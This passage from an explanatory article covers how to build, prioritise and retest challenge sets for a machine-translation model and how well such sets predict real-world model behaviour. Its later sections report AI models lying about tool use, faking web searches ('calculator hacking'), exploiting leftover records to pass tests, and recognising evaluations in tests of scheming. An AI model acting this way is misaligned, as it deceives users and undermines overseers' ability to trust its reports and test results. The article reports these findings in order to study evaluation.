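One manager told Robertson and colleagues that the aim was to "reduce the length of the tail end of users that have poor experience". That aim is a reason to fix the invoice problem even if another fault causes minor trouble for more people. It also concerns fairness, because the same people may encounter several faults.

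Logs often lack the information needed to find such groups. The people misled by errors in the museum study knew little Spanish, but a translation log doesn't normally record which languages a user can read. A team would have to ask its users or test the product with people from the groups it is worried about.

### The ANGLER user study

To learn how people weigh such evidence, Robertson and colleagues gave ANGLER to seven people who worked on translation at Apple. Three were engineers and four had roles in areas such as product management, design or analytics. The participants thought aloud while exploring training data and user requests from their own English-to-Spanish model in video sessions of 45 minutes to an hour.

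The participants first looked through the set of number mismatches, then chose a topic that interested them and explored it. Finally, they imagined that professional translators could grade or correct up to 2,000 sentences for them, and explained how they would divide those sentences among the challenge sets.

All seven knew a little Spanish, but most didn't know enough to judge a translation. They tended to look first for sets with a low ChrF score, a low familiarity score (meaning that the requests were unlike the training data), and a low share of training sentences compared with user requests. Five sorted the table of sets by at least one of these, and four of those five also preferred larger sets. One engineer thought "a statistical way" was better than relying on personal judgment.

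These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The familiarity score and the share of training sentences tend to rise and fall together because of how ANGLER calculates them, so a set's poor results on both aren't independent evidence of a problem. ChrF barely changes when a digit is wrong, and newer scores that need no reference translation are also poor at detecting errors that change important facts, according to *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026).

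None of the participants relied on the figures alone. When they read the sentences, they found that some sets contained spam, pornography or automated messages, and one participant said they would use discretion instead of just following the numbers. Three considered what was at stake in the conversations. One of those three also asked how likely an error was to mislead somebody, as a wrong date might.

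Two participants wanted to save the translators for complicated errors, since a program can find number mismatches. For simple patterns, an engineer suggested varying existing training sentences, such as by replacing "Sunday" in "I ate breakfast on Sunday" with each of the other days. The most urgent faults to fix may therefore not be the best use of translators' time. The number fault in the invented translation system, for example, could be the most urgent and still require none of the 2,000 sentences.

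Most participants declined to divide up the budget, even though it was imaginary and they agreed the task was realistic. They didn't have time to examine the long list of sets, and many wanted more information or to pick out parts of a set. Robertson and colleagues therefore reported how people reasoned but not their allocations.

The study did not test whether the participants' choices would have found more translation errors than another method. Robertson and colleagues believe that reading sentences alongside the figures led to more interesting ideas about users' needs, but this is their own assessment of seven coworkers using a tool the researchers had built. They suggest that a better test would give people a real budget and have translators grade the sentences they choose. The invented translator's developers could spend half of that budget on sets they picked and half on random requests,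 then compare the number of severe errors in each half.

### Disagreements over what matters

Two of the seven disagreed about sexually explicit messages. One wanted the company to put its resources into uses that matched its values, such as helping small business owners. The other argued that there was no reason to treat explicit content differently if users were translating it.

Both positions have some merit. A company can't fix everything and has to decide what its product is for. But the topic of a message is a poor guide to the harm an error would do. A person reporting a sexual assault to the police may use the same words as a pornographic advertisement, and a mistranslation could ruin the report. Ranking errors by their consequences would deal with that case, but it wouldn't settle how much effort an ordinary erotic chat deserves compared with an invoice, because that depends on what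 the company values.

This is why one data scientist in the earlier interviews called prioritisation "not just a pure data science question". Finding that a fault affects 60 requests instead of six may settle some arguments, but a team can't avoid value judgments by relying on data alone. Even a random sample of requests gives the most weight to the most common uses.

### Two faults and one score

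Suppose the invented translator also leaves out the opening question mark, "¿", in 2,000 of the 100,000 requests. Readers can nearly always tell that the sentence is a question anyway, and many Spanish speakers omit the mark in casual messages. Omitting it looks careless in a business letter, though, and visible flaws can put people off a product. In the museum study, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again at 2.81 out of 5 after harmless errors in the English and 2.90 after misleading errors, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both ratings were slightly but significantly below the 3.00 that visitors gave after errors that changed the meaning without affecting their choice.

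To rank the two faults, the developers could multiply each count by a weight for severity. Published schemes give different results:

| Weights | 60 severe number errors | 2,000 missing question marks | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error counts as 1 | 60 | 2,000 | Question marks |
| Freitag and colleagues: major error 5, minor punctuation error 0.1 | 300 | 200 | Numbers |
| The same, but with minor punctuation errors counted as 1 | 300 | 2,000 | Question marks |
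| *LQM*: critical error 25, minor error 1 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Question marks |

*LQM* (2026), a scheme for scoring translations, gives critical errors five times the weight that Freitag and colleagues give major ones. It still ranks the question marks first because it has no special weight for punctuation.

The table leaves out the other 240 number errors among the flagged requests. If the developers count those as minor, the number fault scores 1,740 under *LQM* and still comes second. If they count them as major, with a weight of 5, it scores 2,700 and comes first. Someone who sees only the final scores can't tell that the order depends on how the developers classified errors like a wrong football score.

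Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors because it gave stable rankings of translation systems while still distinguishing between them. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) also compared sets of weights by the stability of their rankings. Counting a critical error as 10 gave an average rank correlation of 0.27, while counting it as 25 gave 0.05. This is a sensible way to choose weights for comparing systems, but it doesn't measure harm to users, so it can't show how many missing question marks are as bad as a wrong dose.

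How a score combines its parts can matter as much as the weights. Popov and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in eight translations of each passage, one of them by a human, and rate each translation's accuracy and fluency. The human translations narrowly came first when the researchers averaged the two ratings, but third when they used a weighted count of the marked errors.

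Arguing about the judgment directly is easier. With 60 severe errors and 2,000 missing question marks, the number fault should be fixed first if one severe error is worse than about 33 missing question marks. Because the 60 is uncertain, the break-even point could be anywhere from 20 to 57. Most people would probably consider a wrong dose worse than 57 missing question marks, so the developers needn't check more requests before deciding. People might be less sure about a price that is wrong by a dollar, which suggests that the definition of "severe" needs a minimum error size.

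Safety engineers use scores of this kind too, but they can handle the worst failures separately. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a method from aerospace and medical devices to AI agents, and ranks failures by the product of severity, probability and exposure. A rare disaster and a common nuisance can get the same score, but the system also sends failures in certain severity categories to a human reviewer. The invented translator's developers could likewise put any fault known to change doses unnoticed at the top of the list, and use a score only for the rest.

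If managers want a single ranked list, the developers can print the weights beside it, along with the counts of 60 severe number errors, 240 others and 2,000 missing question marks. A manager who thinks the company has undervalued its business customers can then raise the weight for punctuation and see whether the ranking changes. The order of work may differ from the ranking anyway, since a short program might restore most of the question marks in an afternoon while the developers are still repairing the training data for numbers.

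## Retesting after a fix and keeping the set useful

Suppose the developers of the invented translator correct the 60 bad price-list translations and retrain the model. They can rerun the challenge set to check whether the fault is gone, but some fixes make the old cases useless as a test.

Some practitioners whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed treated more training data as the default fix. Others blocked certain outputs, used a lookup table to set the output for certain inputs, or changed how people used the product. Teams that build on another company's language model often edit the prompt instead. One of Lee and Kahng's interviewees said, "if we could fix it with prompting, we did".

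| Fix | Effect on the existing cases | A fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| Adding training data | Any case that goes into the training data stops being a test | New cases with the same trigger |
| Repairing or removing bad training data | Little, if the cases themselves stay out of training | The same cases, plus some new ones |
| Changing the prompt | Cases that appear in the prompt, or that guided its wording, are no longer new | New cases in different wording |
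| Block list or lookup table | Listed cases pass automatically | Unlisted variants, and harmless inputs that the list might catch |
| Cleaning up inputs before the model receives them | Results from the model alone don't reflect the fix | The same cases, sent through the whole app |
| Changing the interface | Users may stop sending inputs like these | Requests from people using the new interface |

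A lookup table that turns "$1,100" into "1100 dólares" would correct the sentence the user reported but leave "$1,450" as it was. With an interface change, the score can instead understate the benefit. If the app asked senders to confirm each amount, fewer errors would reach readers, but the model's failure rate on the set would stay the same.

Teams sometimes choose the quickest fix, especially if an error affects many people or is very offensive. They may add a block list first and retrain the model later. They should then test the retrained model with the block list switched off, because otherwise they can't tell which fix is working.

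### Reserving sibling cases

Passing a case that was used to develop a fix is weak evidence that the fix works on other cases. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite smaller models' prompts after seeing which questions those models got wrong. In one experiment, accuracy on the test questions was 95.3% when GPT-5 had seen those questions and 73.4% when it hadn't.

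A retest needs some cases that were reserved before anyone started on the fix. These cases have the same suspected trigger as the others, but nobody trains on them, puts them in a prompt or reads them for ideas. Inoculation by fine-tuning relies on the same kind of split. Close variants have to stay on the same side of the split. If the hypothetical translator trains on the short version of a sentence about $1,100, the long version is no longer a new case.

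Sibling cases that are too alike can also give a false impression. *TextReg* (2026) describes how automatically improved prompts accumulate narrow instructions that suit particular examples. Such a prompt may still do well on unseen cases from the same source but get worse on harder or slightly different ones. The invented translator's developers could therefore reserve some sentences they wrote themselves and some real requests from the log for retesting.

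Reserved cases lose their value if a team keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions of the translator all have a true failure rate of 20%, and their errors are independent. Each version would get ten of 50 cases wrong on average, but the best would typically get only about six wrong. A team that picked this version would seem to have cut the failure rate from 20% to 12%, even though the true rate was still 20%.

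This kind of luck probably explains part of the gap between tuning and test results. In Mitra and Mahmud's 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose an average of 7.9 percentage points on the cases used to choose the prompt, but 5.2 on held-out cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a similar gap between 24 tuning tasks and 500 test tasks on different topics, and attributes it to choosing on a small sample with a noisy grader. Small sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but differed by about eight percentage points on 120 held-out cases.

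### Regression to the mean

Suppose 40 prompts each make a model fail half the time, and a team puts them in its challenge set because each one failed once. If the team reruns all 40 without changing anything, about 20 will pass. A useless fix would therefore appear to cut the failure rate from 100% to about 50%.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result usually owe some of it to chance, so their next result tends to be less extreme. If case $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, that is also its chance of getting into the set after one run. The expected failure rate of the chosen cases on a second run is therefore

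$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The expected failure rate on retest without a fix is 50% when every failure probability $p_i$ is one half. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rate is two-thirds, so a third of the chosen cases would pass with no fix. The problem disappears only if every case either always fails or never does.

Chance plays a large part in real results too. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed a public collection of runs in which two Llama models had each tried 522 software problems at least four times. Differences between runs of the same model on the same problem accounted for 42% of the variation in results. The models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model retried 1,068 problems that it had failed. It solved 15.1% of them on a plain retry and 18.5% when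 given a diagnosis of its error, so the diagnosis added only 3.4 percentage points.

A team should therefore measure the baseline again by running the old and new versions on the same cases, ideally several times each, and ignoring the run used to choose the cases. Suppose the old version failed on all 40 prompts in that original run. If it now fails on 20 and the new version fails on eight, the fix has reduced the failures by 12. Comparing the new version with the original run would have given a reduction of 32.

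Shi and Assunção used the same principle to test whether some models are better suited to particular problems. For each problem, they used half of the runs to pick the model that had done better, then measured its success on the other half. Picking models this way gained only 0.09 percentage points over always using the model that was better overall.

Rerunning the old version can also expose faults in the test. *Decided or Open?* (2026) describes a check of 80 archived failures in which a program had reproduced the known correct fix for a bug. Of the 71 that reached a verdict on a rerun, 68 passed, mostly because the testing software had caused the original failure. Most archived failures of other kinds were real, since 147 of 160 sampled failed again.

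### Comparing two versions case by case

After working on the translator's other fault, swapped digits in euro amounts, the developers run the old and new versions on 50 reserved sentences:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 32 | 3 |
| **Old version fails** | 12 | 3 |

The number of wrong amounts falls from 15 to six. The new version repaired 12 cases and broke three, and the other 35 provide no evidence about which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 15 changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other. The exact sign test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction:

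$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{15}{0}+\binom{15}{1}+\binom{15}{2}+\binom{15}{3}}{2^{15}} = \frac{1{,}152}{32{,}768} \approx 0.035$$

That is about once in 28 tests, so the improvement is probably real. The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent and that the developers chose them without regard to whether the old version had failed on them.

The two totals alone are not enough for this test. Repairing nine cases and breaking none would also reduce the failures from 15 to six, but $p$ would then be about 0.004. Case-by-case results also show how many cases a change has affected. When Mitra and Mahmud tested a rewritten prompt on 49 questions about hearsay in American law, the model got one fewer right than before, but 17 results had changed, with eight answers corrected and nine broken.

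### Why a separate regression set is needed

The euro sentences can't show whether the fix damaged anything else, such as the translation of "the 19th century" as "el siglo XIX". A regression set should include such cases, along with ordinary requests without numbers.

A team that tests only on failures may choose the wrong fix. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two ways of correcting formal specifications written by language models. On one group of tasks, having models review their own work fixed 159 wrong specifications, while the paper's method fixed 104. But self-review also broke 254 correct specifications, compared with 12 for the paper's method.

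It is hard to predict what a change will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which correct answers a model would lose after an update, but no signal worked in every case. The safest policy is therefore to rerun the set after any change that could matter. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of essential tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the team changes the model, the prompt, the search system or the main documents.

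A new failure in the regression set doesn't always mean that something has broken. If each of 200 cases passes 99% of the time, the chance that all 200 pass is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

An unchanged model would therefore produce at least one failure in 87% of tests. The developers should run each failing case several more times on both versions before rejecting the new one.

False alarms are even more common when cases are related. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) randomly divided the users of one unchanged system into two halves and compared them, repeating this with many divisions. A test that treated every turn of a conversation as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the divisions, partly because a few heavy users could shift a rate. *CASPER* (2026) favours looking for damage in groups of similar cases, because a group's results are less sensitive to chance than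 a single case and more informative than the overall score. If four of the invented translator's ten sentences about centuries fail after a change, they are much stronger evidence of damage than four unrelated failures.

### Test sets that grow with the prompt

After each failure, Lee and Kahng's tool generates similar cases and keeps them in the test set. It also suggests a change to the prompt and runs the old and new prompts on every case collected so far. Lee and Kahng also ran a controlled experiment on the tool.

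Sixteen university students in South Korea used both this tool and a simpler version to write instructions for moderating comments, one set for a campus forum and one for restaurant reviews, with up to ten minutes for each. The simpler version let them edit the prompt and add their own test cases, but didn't generate cases or suggest prompt changes. Afterwards, the students labelled 20 real posts as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers compared those labels with the model's decisions under each student's instructions.

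| Average per student | Simpler version | Full tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the test set | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Words in the instructions | 81.2 | 111.1 |
| Decisions that differed from those under the starting prompt | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Agreement with the student's labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the model misses problematic posts or flags acceptable ones. The improvement in F1 was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.024), but the difference in the number of changed decisions was not. The 20 posts are better evidence than the students' own test sets, because the students had used those sets to guide the prompts.

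The experiment doesn't show that the growing test set caused the improvement. The full tool also suggested changes to the prompt, and those suggestions might have helped just as much with a fixed set. The students labelled the posts after using each tool, so the tool could also have influenced what they considered acceptable. The result may not apply to a professional team that works on a product for months, because the experiment used 16 students, ten-minute tasks and a choice between two labels.

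One student pointed out that the test set would keep growing and wanted to hide cases whose results never changed. Hiding them would make the list easier to read, but the tool should still run them, because a later change might break a case that has always passed.

### Failure and regression sets in Pioneer Agent

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that automatically retrains small models after they fail. The system keeps a failure set of outputs that a grader has marked wrong and a regression set of outputs that were right. By default, it accepts a new model only if it scores at least 96% on the failure set and breaks no more than two cases in the regression set. Otherwise, the system tries again or returns to the previous model. It also checks each new model against the previous round's failures, so that a new repair doesn't undo an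 old one.

In one trial, a model sorted 2,999 customer requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. The system wrote 1,254 training examples, some of them corrected versions of those failures. The retrained model got 450 of those 453 requests right but newly failed one of the 198 cases in the regression set. One of the three remaining errors came from the dataset, which had mislabelled a question about the weather as one about a replacement card. When the system added 17 examples to fix the other two, accuracy on those 453 requests fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system went back to the earlier model.

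The 99.3% is not good evidence that the model would handle new requests, because it had trained on corrected versions of the failures. Atreja and colleagues also present the result as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 failures. The regression result is encouraging but imprecise. If the 198 cases were a random sample, the upper end of the Wilson interval for the share of broken cases would be 2.8%, or about 70 of the 2,546 requests that the old model got right.

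Seven other trials provide better evidence because they kept 30% of the cases out of training. They simulated three rounds of increasingly unreliable user data. On one set of maths problems, the system's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2%, while retraining on all the data without filtering lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 64.7%. However, the system's reported accuracy could not fall in these trials, because the system kept the earlier model whenever a new one did worse.

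A limit of two broken cases is easy to apply, but it suits models that give the same answer every time. In the example of 200 cases that each pass 99% of the time, an unchanged model would fail more than two cases in about a third of runs of the set.

### How a challenge set ages

A challenge set becomes less informative as the model improves. Anthropic points out that once a model passes every case, the set can still show when a change makes the model worse, but it can't measure further progress. This is called saturation, and it can make a better model look disappointing. Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

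For a set aimed at one fault, saturation is usually good news. The developers can move cases that the system now passes into the regression set, which Anthropic calls "graduating" them. The invented translator's developers might move the 20 sentences with dollar amounts that the old version got wrong, plus a few in each of the other formats. Because the whole team will see those cases after every change, the cases can no longer serve as reserved siblings, and the next fix will need new ones.

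Even 40 passes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of about 7%. If a wrong amount could do serious harm, harder cases are worth writing, such as sentences with three amounts or a price inside a long legal clause.

The requests users send also change. If the translator's app added voice input, for instance, more amounts might arrive as "eleven hundred dollars", which the old set doesn't cover. The developers could draw a fresh sample from the log every few months, again choosing requests by their English text and not by whether the translation was wrong. They should run both the old and new versions of the translator on this sample. Otherwise, if the new requests are harder, they might wrongly conclude that the model got worse.

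Another weakness of published cases is that later models may train on them and pass because they have learned the answers. Something similar happened in some of Anthropic's internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records that earlier attempts had left in the project's history. A team can guard against both problems by starting each run from a clean copy and keeping some of its cases private. If an older model scored equally well on the public and private cases, but a new one does much better on the public ones, the new model has probably trained on them.

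## What a challenge-set score says about the model as a whole

Suppose the developers of the invented translator tell a manager that it got 20 of 100 sentences with dollar amounts wrong. The manager might conclude that the translator has a fault, that a competitor's product would be safer, or that the translator is simply bad. Each conclusion needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
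|---|---|
| The failure exists | One wrong output that the developers can reproduce |
| It is systematic | Failures on varied new cases, chosen without looking at the outputs |
| Model B handles it better than model A | Both models' results on the same cases, chosen in a way that favours neither |
| It is rare in use | A random sample of real requests, or cases that the developers can weight to match real use |
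| The model is good or bad overall | Results on everything users need it for, and a judgment about which failures matter most |

### Whether the failure exists and is systematic

Challenge sets are best at showing that a failure exists, since one clear case is enough. Ruling out a failure is much harder, because by the rule of three, even 100 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

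Twenty errors in 100 new sentences also show that the translator's fault is systematic. But the result applies only to the model the developers tested, and another model trained the same way might not have the fault.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting values of the small final layer that outputs the answer.

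"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random seed used in training, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on an ordinary test. HANS is a challenge set designed to catch models that make this judgment by looking for shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Guessing would score 50% on sentences like these, but the copies' scores ranged from 0% to 66%, a difference the ordinary test did not reveal.

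Other results were similar for every copy. No copy scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", which does not imply "The student stopped the doctor". A researcher who tested only one copy would have correctly concluded that BERT fails on passives after this training, but could have been badly wrong about swapped names.

The differences between copies seem to reflect what they learned. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the copies that did well on this part of HANS and those that did badly had settled into separate regions of the space of possible weights.

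Suppose the translator's failure rate falls from 20% to 2% after the developers correct the price-list translations and retrain it. Retraining on the uncorrected data, with the examples in a different order, might also have lowered the rate. On swapped names, the standard deviation between copies of BERT was 17 percentage points, so a 20-point gap between two copies could easily be luck. BERT is small and old, and newer models may vary less. But to be confident that the correction worked, the developers would need to train several versions with it and several without. If they can train only one, they can still say that the new translator is better on these sentences, but they will be less sure that the correction is the reason.

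### Whether one model handles it better than another

Comparing two models on a challenge set can be unfair if the developers chose the cases because one of the models failed on them. Suppose translators A and B each get 10% of sentences with dollar amounts wrong, and their errors are unrelated. The developers collect 100 sentences that A got wrong and run both translators on them. If each translator always gives the same output for the same sentence, A will fail on all 100 and B on about ten. B will seem far better, although the two are equally good. Running A again won't remove this bias because A's failures are consistent. A rerun only corrects for regression to the mean, which occurs when some of the original failures happened by chance.

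In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this bias with 18 language models and four test sets. They used a program that makes a test harder by removing the examples that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. The program trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each example, then discards the examples that most of the classifiers get right.

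A tested model that had the same base model as the adversary nearly always fell several places in the ranking. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. The researchers had trained the tested models separately from the adversaries, so the bias extends to other models with the same base as the one used to choose the cases. A team that builds a challenge set from its current translator's failures will probably also be unfair to the next version if both have the same base.

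Two other problems made the rankings unreliable. First, the scores after filtering were so close together that a few examples could change a model's rank. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, when guessing would score about 33%. Second, the filtering tended to keep examples whose correct answer was in dispute. Five people had labelled each example in two of the test sets, and stronger adversaries left more of the examples that the labellers had disagreed on. A team should therefore check the answers to its hardest cases with particular care.

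The same bias probably arises when people write the cases. In one collection, writers tried to fool the model RoBERTa, which then scored well below chance on their examples, while most other models scored at about chance. Phang and colleagues had few such collections to study, so this evidence is weaker.

Current safety tests have this problem too. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports that two older models did worse than Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful help. OpenAI says it expected this because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. It also ran a test in which automated attackers adapted to each model's answers. Astra did better on that test too, which is stronger evidence of an improvement.

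The simplest remedy for the two translators is to choose sentences by their English text alone. If the developers have already run both translators on 1,000 random sentences with dollar amounts, they could instead keep every sentence that at least one translator got wrong. That would give about 190 sentences, and each translator would fail on about 100 of them. This set is fair to both because it includes every sentence that only one of them got wrong.

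### Whether it is rare in use

A model's failure rate on a challenge set can be hundreds of times the failure's prevalence in real use, but it might still help to predict changes in that prevalence. If a new model fails more often on the set, users may also see more failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI, using three releases of the models behind ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

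The researchers compared two methods. The first used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had earlier led models to misbehave. The second replayed ordinary traffic. The researchers took a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies. After each release, the researchers used the same grader to measure how often the new model actually misbehaved.

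For nine categories of forbidden content, the researchers predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common with each new release. They made each prediction in two ways, by comparing the old and new models' shares of unsafe replies to the challenging prompts, and by comparing their rates of misbehaviour in the conversations simulated by replay. Three releases and nine categories gave 27 predictions, and in 13 of these the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

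| Correct predictions of direction | Challenging prompts | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed at least 1.5 times | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Real rate changed less than that | 9 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| All | 16 of 27 | 20 of 27 |

Replay was much better at predicting large changes, but three of the challenging prompts' six misses came from one category. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so these prompts predicted no change for all three releases, and the researchers counted the ties as wrong. Without that category, the challenging prompts correctly predicted 7 of 10 large changes and replay predicted 9. Across changes of every size, the two methods were nearly equal, at 16 of 24 for the challenging prompts and 17 of 24 for replay.

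Counting the ties as misses is still reasonable, because the real rate of extremist content changed each time and a set that every model passes can't detect that. But the result is stronger evidence about what happens when a challenge set becomes too easy than about challenge sets in general.

The challenging prompts also seem to have measured something broader than each category. For GPT-5.1, they predicted an increase in all eight other categories, but the real rate fell in four. For GPT-5.2, they predicted a decrease in all eight, but the real rate rose in three. The prompts may have mainly reflected how strict each model was with difficult requests of any kind.

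### Forecasting the rate itself

Replay gives a forecast of the real rate directly. If 30 of 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. The challenging prompts need a conversion, because their failure rates are so much higher. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the share of unsafe replies to the challenging prompts and $q$ is the share in real use. They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the three earlier models, then put in GPT-5.4's result. For harassment, $\alpha$ works out at about 0.43, so doubling the failure rate on the prompts would raise the forecast by about 35%. Three models are very few for fitting a line, but there were no others to use.

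The last three columns give rates per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4:

| Category | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Forecast from those prompts | Forecast from replay | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
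| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The failure rates on the challenging prompts don't even put the categories in the right order. GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on violence as on sexual content in those prompts, but in real use it produced forbidden sexual content eight times as often as forbidden violent content. A team that ranked a model's faults by their failure rates in different challenge sets could also get the order wrong.

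Replay forecasts were closer to the actual rate than challenging-prompt forecasts in six of the nine categories. These included all four categories in which the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only two of the other five. Before the researchers corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts, replay had been closer in eight of the nine. They found the error after seeing the actual rates, so they no longer treat this comparison as a confirmed prediction.

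### Where replay did badly

Williams and colleagues also tried the simplest forecast, that nothing will change, using 20 categories that now included misbehaviour such as lying about tools. Replay was closer than that forecast in 11 of the 20, but its average score was slightly worse, so there is no evidence that it was better overall.

Replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes but did worse in 6 of the 9 with small ones. This is partly expected, because a no-change forecast is more accurate the less the rate changes. Nobody knows before release which categories will change a lot, so the overall comparison is fairer.

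The two methods made their largest errors on different behaviors. GPT-5.4 lied about tools 207 times per 100,000 replies, up from 65 for the previous model. Replay had predicted 198, while a forecast of no change would have missed the threefold rise. But replay also predicted that the rate of presenting fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000 replies, and it rose to 322.

Replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main problem was that the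 simulated replies came from a different system than the one that serves users. They have since fixed this, but the study doesn't show how well the improved version predicts a new release.

All of this concerns one company's models, and the same grader produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up as errors. The study is good evidence that ordinary traffic can reveal large changes that a challenge set misses, but weaker evidence that replay gives accurate rates. OpenAI's own use of the method seems to reflect this, since its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives replay estimates mainly as a check for serious deterioration. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model.

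Replay should be easier with the invented translator, because each request stands alone and the translator uses no tools. Before releasing a new version, the developers could run it on last month's requests and grade a random sample of the translations, weighted towards those that their number rule flags.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's logs, and a team that hasn't launched its product doesn't have any. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. These conversations took place in 2023 and 2024, with much older models. Forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

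In their follow-up, Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at roughly the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predate that fault. But the errors in the estimated rates were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks than for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so they gave the models little chance to go wrong in a long task.

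A translation team without a log could replay a collection of public messages in the same way. It would probably learn something about ordinary chat, but much less about invoices or medical letters if the collection contained few of them.

### When a model can recognise a test

Failure rates on artificial tests can also mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The main clues seem to have been obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

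A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of cases when it was tested for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), but never in tests of coding and mathematics. Recognition is therefore a more serious problem for tests of deception than for tests of skill. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests more often. It therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, an AI news publication.

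The challenging prompts predicted real use less well than replay did, but probably not because models recognized them as tests, since those prompts also came from real conversations. The risk that a model will recognize a test is a further reason to build challenge sets from a log where possible. An ordinary translation model is unlikely to translate numbers more accurately because it recognizes a test, but a team checking whether an AI agent lies about its work should make the cases look like real tasks.

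### Whether the model is good or bad overall

The manager can learn very little from the number fault about whether the translator is good, because the translator might be excellent at everything else. An average score isn't enough on its own either, because in the 2017 study BLEU barely rose while success on the challenge set rose by 21 percentage points.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) says that people often judge a whole model by its result on a targeted test. It argues that language researchers, reacting against hype, had begun to describe the best systems as less capable than they were.

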